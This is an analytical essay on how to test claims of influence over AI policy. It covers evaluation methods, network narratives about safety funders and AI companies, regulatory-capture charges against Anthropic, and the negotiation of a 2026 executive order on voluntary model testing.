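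Many organizations relied on "impact trackers", which mostly record downloads, briefings and press mentions. One think tank that works to end violent conflicts went further, rating each publication or meeting by whether it had given decision-makers new knowledge, changed their attitudes or changed their behaviour. This at least separates reaching decision-makers from influencing them, but the think tank acknowledged that its staff were grading their own work.

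Think tanks also write impact stories, usually after a success. Suppose a think tank with no influence makes 50 recommendations a year, and governments adopt 4 percent of such recommendations anyway. If the adoptions are independent, the think tank would have an 87 percent chance of at least one apparent success each year. An impact report that listed all its recommendations would let readers judge whether the success was more than luck.

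### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Professional evaluators have developed methods for cases in which experiments are impossible. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis around 2000. It has six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect.
2. Set out a theory of change, the chain of events by which the work was supposed to lead to the result, along with its assumptions and the other factors that might explain the result.
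3. Collect the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write a first account of the contribution and identify its weak points.
5. Gather more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account.

Under this method, an organization must explain how a report was supposed to reach a decision, which most impact stories leave out. But the organization often supplies the theory of change, so the evaluator may spend most of the time confirming it. The evaluator usually concludes that the organization "contributed", without saying how much. If ten think tanks had urged the government to put location features in chips, all ten could be found to have contributed.

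Outcome harvesting, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues, starts from a change and works back to the organization's part in it. An evaluator agrees with the client on what they need to learn, searches documents for changes in what officials or institutions did, and drafts a short description of each change and how the organization contributed. The organization's staff then correct the descriptions and make them more precise. Independent people who know the events confirm or dispute a selection of the descriptions, and the evaluator interprets the results and helps the client use them.

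Outcome harvesting suits work with open-ended aims, such as fellowships, because nobody has to predict the results in advance. But it mostly collects changes that staff noticed and were pleased with. The outsiders who check these changes may be friends of the organization, and they may know that a meeting happened without knowing whether it mattered. An evaluator can reduce the bias toward successes by asking staff to list every recommendation they made in the period, including those that officials rejected.

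### Three published claims

Organizations that work on AI often publish claims that are true but too vague to show influence. The table rewrites three of them in a form that evidence could refute.

| Published claim | Checkable version | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk drew responses from world leaders | Without the statement, Britain would not have announced an AI safety summit on 7 June 2023 | Use is well documented, but the checkable version is doubtful |
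| More than 80 Horizon fellows took full-time placements | Without the fellowship, at least a quarter of them would not have worked on technology policy in government | Plausible but untested |
| RAND made initial recommendations for parts of Biden's AI order | At least one provision reached the White House first from RAND | Fairly likely, though being first is not the same as making the difference |

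The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September, which is strong evidence of use but doesn't show that it influenced a decision. The British summit is a better test because it was a government decision, announced eight days after the statement. However, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. A planning paper dated before 30 May would refute the claim that the statement prompted the summit.

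The Horizon Institute's figure is good evidence of activity. Its fellows had applied to work in policy, so some would have found government jobs anyway. Horizon could estimate how many by comparing the fellows with finalists it turned down. If 60 percent of the fellows and 40 percent of the finalists later worked in government, the fellowship would account for about 16 of the 80. Even that may be too high, because Horizon presumably chose the stronger candidates. The comparison would not show whether the fellows changed any policy.

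RAND's claim is the most modest of the three and, given how early it publicly proposed reporting on large training runs, the best supported.

### Who gains from overstating influence

Bressan and Hoxtell's interviewees said that large foundations and public funders increasingly ask about "return on investment" and "value for money". These questions add to the pressure on think tanks to claim credit and encourage them to measure whatever is easiest to count. Prestige may make the problem worse. Research by Benjamin Lyons and others, cited by Oeri and colleagues, found that high-status lobbyists were the most likely to overrate their success.

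Officials, by contrast, have an incentive to understate organizations' influence, at least when asked about specific cases. Congressional staff will say in a survey that think tank reports are effective, but the senators' offices that hosted Horizon fellows played down what those fellows had done.

Opponents of a policy decision gain from exaggerating an expert organization's influence, because the decision is easier to attack if it seems to come from an unelected group. They can often quote the organization's own fundraising material, which it wrote to impress donors.

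An organization, the officials it advised and its critics have opposing incentives, so a fact they all accept is probably true. For example, RAND and Senator Cruz agree that RAND advised the White House on Biden's order, but disagree about how much the advice mattered.

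## Testing claims that a funded network controls AI policy

Opponents of a policy sometimes draw a diagram linking a donor to think tanks, congressional offices and AI companies, and conclude that the donor controls policy. This is a network narrative, an account that infers control from financial, professional and personal ties. People make such claims about both foundations that worry about catastrophic AI risks and companies that build AI.

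### The story about Open Philanthropy

The fullest version of this claim is still Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It starts with the grants to Horizon, RAND and CSET from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and adds grants to CNAS and links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a senior Open Philanthropy staff member held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

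Two academics quoted in the article, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, argued that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They also thought licensing advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect the leading companies from competitors.

In the strongest version of this claim, nobody has to give orders. Congress has few staff who understand AI. A foundation that funds the researchers who write proposals, the witnesses who present them and the aides who read them can affect which problems seem urgent, even if they are all sincere. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described part of this process when he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that regulators might later hire the kind of experts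 his foundation supports.

A stronger version of the claim appeared in a 2023 article that credited the October 2022 chip controls to "longtermists", members of the effective altruism movement who prioritize preventing disasters that could affect the distant future. Much of its evidence was about careers. One of the experts it named, Kevin Wolf, joined CSET in February 2022, but Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Wolf praised them before Congress a year after joining, when the rule was already four months old. The article's fallback claim was that longtermists at least approved of the policy, which isn't evidence of influence. The record supports at most a modest role for CSET's research, though its former staff in the White House may have mattered more.

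The amounts of money in these stories have also grown. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on harms from future AI at more than $330 million. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). By May 2026 the conservative Bull Moose Project had counted $5.9 billion over six years, but its total included political causes and general grantmaking. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion since 2011, much of it for global health and farm animals, so a figure of that size is little evidence of how much was spent on AI policy.

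### The same story about AI companies

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, argued in September 2026 that AI companies and a few wealthy investors were running an "influence operation". It said their early spending on the Trump administration had produced clear returns and that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* instead traced the careers of people in the industry's campaign against AI laws back to one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory.

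Sacks made a different accusation against one company, Anthropic. In October 2025 he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win rules that would hurt its competitors.

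The two stories overlap because both include Anthropic. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) connected organizations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic, placing the company in the safety network. The Campaign Legal Center had counted it as part of the industry.

### Turning lines into dated claims

A line in a diagram has no date and doesn't refer to any decision, so it can't be shown to be wrong. The investigator should rewrite each line as a claim about what would have happened without the person or organization at one end of it, then grade the claim by the five kinds of evidence.

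| Line in the diagram | Dated claim | Best public evidence | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to RAND to the Senate | RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing plan in April 2023, and without it two senators would not have proposed licences that year | Access to congressional staff | The senators took the idea from Alstott, and the funder wanted them to |
| Open Philanthropy to Horizon to Senator Banks | Without a Horizon fellow, Banks would not have introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 | Connection | The fellow worked on the bill |
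| Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety to Humans First | Without Humans First's letter of 18 May 2026, Trump would not have ordered a testing framework | Connection, and a public request to Trump | The original funder still steers the group |
| AI investors to super PACs to Congress | Without super PAC money, a particular member would have voted differently on a particular bill | Connection | The money changed the vote |
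| Anthropic to state legislatures | Without Anthropic, California would not have passed SB 53 in September 2025 | Public support for the bill | That support was decisive |
| Meta to the White House | Without Mark Zuckerberg, AI companies would not have signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 | Use of a draft, according to press reports | Nobody else would have arranged one |

Some of these claims may be true, but none has been established. The licensing plan has the most detailed record of access. On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by a different billionaire, and wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had received it. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said the plan wasn't final. Politico reported that Sam Altman,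 OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license AI companies, so the senators had at least one other source for the idea.

As the email illustrates, published papers can understate what researchers tell officials in private. A remark by RAND's head, Jason Matheny, suggests the same. The Washington Examiner reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. This is better evidence that officials used RAND's work than a fundraising brochure would be, because Matheny was speaking to staff. But leaders also like to tell their staff that the work matters, and "informed" is vague.

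### What the funders, fellows and companies answer

Grants, salaries, job placements and some meetings are well documented, and the people involved rarely dispute them. They do deny that anyone directs the network or that its members share one intention.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Politico that the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. He called the idea that money motivated its grantees "misguided". RAND cited rules that stop funders from influencing its findings. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. Berger has said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", rejecting the suggestion that it acts for one company.

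These denials are weak evidence, because an organization would issue them whether or not a funder had pressured it. Disagreements inside the supposed network are better evidence. Alstott, Matheny and CNAS's Paul Scharre all supported licensing, but in June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on export controls, and that some doubted effective altruism. Horizon published profiles of two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at BIS, and both received offers to stay in government. Their jobs and offers are evidence of access, but they don't show what either fellow recommended or whether a superior took the advice.

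Matsakis reported, citing one unnamed source, that CNAS had been working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a new group that also received money from Open Philanthropy. This is some evidence of coordination, but organizations with similar aims often work together, whoever funds them. Showing that a funder directed their work would require other evidence, such as a grant agreement that specified a recommendation or an email asking a researcher to change one.

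### Counting everyone else

The share of officials with a link to the network depends heavily on which officials the investigator counts, so the same network can look marginal or dominant. The Washington Examiner counted Horizon fellows in 15 congressional offices. If these were all members' personal offices, they would make up about 3 percent of the 535. But in 2023, all three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer had Horizon fellows.

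The better denominator is everyone who worked on the decision. For a Senate bill, that includes committee staff, the sponsors' other aides, the lawyers who draft legislation and the officials senators consulted. This count would probably exclude the biosecurity fellow in Senator Young's office. Other programmes, including those run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, place technical fellows in Congress. The investigator should count their fellows too, and note which side each person took.

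The same question applies to the industry. Sacks came to the White House from a venture capital firm and held office himself, so the link between money and power was more direct in his case than in any involving Horizon. But his background doesn't show that he spoke for AI companies. OpenAI supported the executive order that he helped to stop in May 2026, according to Semafor.

### Why the map is always dense

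Suppose 500 people work on AI policy in Washington, and each has had five ties through jobs, grants, boards or fellowships. The ties fall at random among 100 organizations, and one foundation funds 10 of them. The share of people with at least one tie to something the foundation funds is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

That is about 205 people, none of whom has agreed to anything. If second-hand ties count, someone with 20 close colleagues but no direct tie would almost certainly have a second-hand one. A foundation that funds much of a small field will have an even denser map, because most experts in the field will have worked for one of its grantees.

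The search is also one-sided, because a researcher who starts with a donor and looks for links will record the ones that turn up but not the ones that are missing. A diagram of those links could make a weak one look the same as a $55 million grant. For example, Matsakis connected Americans for Responsible Innovation to effective altruism partly because its co-founder, who was funding the group himself, had helped to start a student group at Harvard.

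A dense map of a funder's network is weak evidence of control. If such a map would appear 95 percent of the time when the funder controls a policy area and 90 percent of the time when the funder is merely active there, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Finding the map would raise the probability of control from 0.25 to only 0.26.

Weiss-Blatt considers the safety groups a top-down movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was more fragmented, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the extinction risks the donors talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, the public should have picked up their main concern. Sacks pointed out that 83 percent of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39 percent in the United States. But in the same polling the figure was 40 percent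 in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, so a campaign aimed at Washington is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Decisions each side lost

An actor that controlled AI policy would rarely lose on the issues it cared about most. Licensing was the safety network's most ambitious proposal in 2023, and no federal licensing system exists. In December 2025, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill, and Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

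AI companies have also lost policy fights. Senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, and California then passed SB 53. Axios reported in July 2026 that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, despite the industry's spending (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). After the November elections, the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Rowe, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, 2026). Access to the White House depends on the president's political needs as well as the companies' money.

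A network's policy defeats are evidence that it lacks control, but not that it lacks influence, since a failed proposal such as Alstott's plan may have made milder ones look reasonable. The investigator should also list the issues before counting wins and losses, because a network can be made to look powerless by counting only its most ambitious requests, or powerful by counting only those nobody opposed.

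The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure also combines money for the rival election networks that OpenAI's president and Anthropic support, so it measures the AI industry's total spending but not how much went to either side.

### Testing a charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's accusation contains three claims that need separate evidence: that Anthropic wanted certain rules, that it caused their adoption, and that the rules help it against competitors.

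Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, but only after Scott Wiener had added the main duties, and much of the bill's content came from SB 1047. Sacks made a broader charge, calling the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy". But state lawmakers have proposed hundreds of AI bills, and many Americans want tighter rules whatever Anthropic does. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected it, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026.

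Whether a rule helps the leading companies depends on who has to pay for it. A licence that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. If the start-up is exempt, only the large company pays. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson made this argument to Politico in 2023, and it fits SB 53, which reserves its main duties for large companies. Venkatasubramanian's objection applies more strongly to licensing, because a start-up that wanted to build a more powerful model would eventually need the government's permission, which its established competitors might already have.

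The September 2026 accord may be closer to what people usually mean by capture. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described an agreement that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). If so, the head of a regulated company wrote the terms on which companies would regulate themselves. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, so the accord did not represent the whole industry.

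### Executive Order 14409

People have used Trump's AI order of 2 June 2026 to support both network stories. One opponent of the May draft called it "just something doomers wanted", while two CSIS researchers took the weaker final version as further confirmation of technology executives' "astonishing sway" over the White House (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*).

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under clause 3(c), nothing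 in the section authorizes a compulsory licence.

Anthropic's Mythos model remains the best explanation for why officials took up the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called an urgent meeting of bank executives about Mythos. Anthropic therefore affected the agenda by building a model, not by funding experts. Officials would probably have acted without Mythos, perhaps a little later, because OpenAI soon released a model with similar abilities.

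The idea of an early look also came from outside the safety network. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, had already proposed a similar period for the government to "kick the tires". The Commerce Department had also signed agreements with leading companies to test models before release, and the order extended that practice to more agencies.

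#### What the May calls changed

The disputed timing of calls to Trump on 21 May affects who could have prompted him to postpone signing his AI executive order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he postponed the signing. Another press account puts Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters about the postponement. If that account is right, their calls could have hardened his decision but not prompted it, which would leave Sacks as the most likely cause among the three. Phone records would show which account is right.

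Trump's stated reason was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, and one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". Sacks may only have had to remind him of what he already thought. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because Trump's staff had invited the executives to a ceremony that he apparently planned to hold.

One account of the final negotiations credits Sacks with too much, or at least places his influence in the wrong period. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who said Sacks had secured the 30-day window and a voluntary framework, and that he and Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. But the leaked May draft was already voluntary, and the clause Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted from it is identical to the one Trump signed. Sacks may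 have won these points before May or defended them afterwards, but the final negotiations did not add them.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that besides the cut from 90 days to 30, the only notable difference between the versions was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

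| Who | What they wanted | What the signed order did |
|---|---|---|
| Humans First and more than 60 Trump supporters | Government examination and approval of the most powerful models before release | Refused approval, made testing voluntary |
| Frazier and Ball | A period for the government to try models early | Included one, as the May draft had |
| Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles | A voluntary first look at new models | Granted |
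| Sacks | A shorter window and no licensing | Granted |
| Some in the industry | A 14-day window | Set 30 days |

These results don't fit the claim that either network controls AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. The group's leader, Amy Kremer, answered that it had separated from the centre before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. Whichever account is right, the order rejected compulsory approval, the group's distinctive request.

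The companies also disagreed with one another, so they did not get their way as a bloc. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that they could not postpone an order forever. Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then revived it, and Trump approved it once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. IAPP described divisions among officials too, with a camp around Sacks that favoured light rules, another around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that wanted tighter limits, and a third around Wiles and Bessent whose plan largely prevailed.

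Sacks's influence on the order is the best documented, mainly on its date and access period. Without him, Trump would probably have signed a version with a 90-day access period on 21 May. Companies' objections to the 90 days helped his case, and Bessent and Wiles deserve much of the credit for the order's survival. No public account traces a provision to an organization that Coefficient funds.

#### What nobody outside can know yet

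That absence is only weak evidence, because reporters concentrated on the last two weeks. The public doesn't know who wrote the first draft, who suggested 90 days, or whether Bessent's staff had read think tank papers on testing. If the 90-day figure appeared in a funded organization's private memo before it appeared in a Treasury draft, the case that the safety network shaped the May version would be much stronger.

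White House records from Trump's current term won't open to public requests until January 2034, assuming he serves until January 2029. Until then, an investigator could request earlier drafts from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, though some of these may be classified.

The order's effects could also provide evidence about capture. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose trusted partners could end up picking winners. If the partners are mostly customers or investors of the developers that supported the order, an investigator would have reason to ask who proposed them. The classified tests will make this harder to investigate, since outsiders may not learn which models qualified or why.
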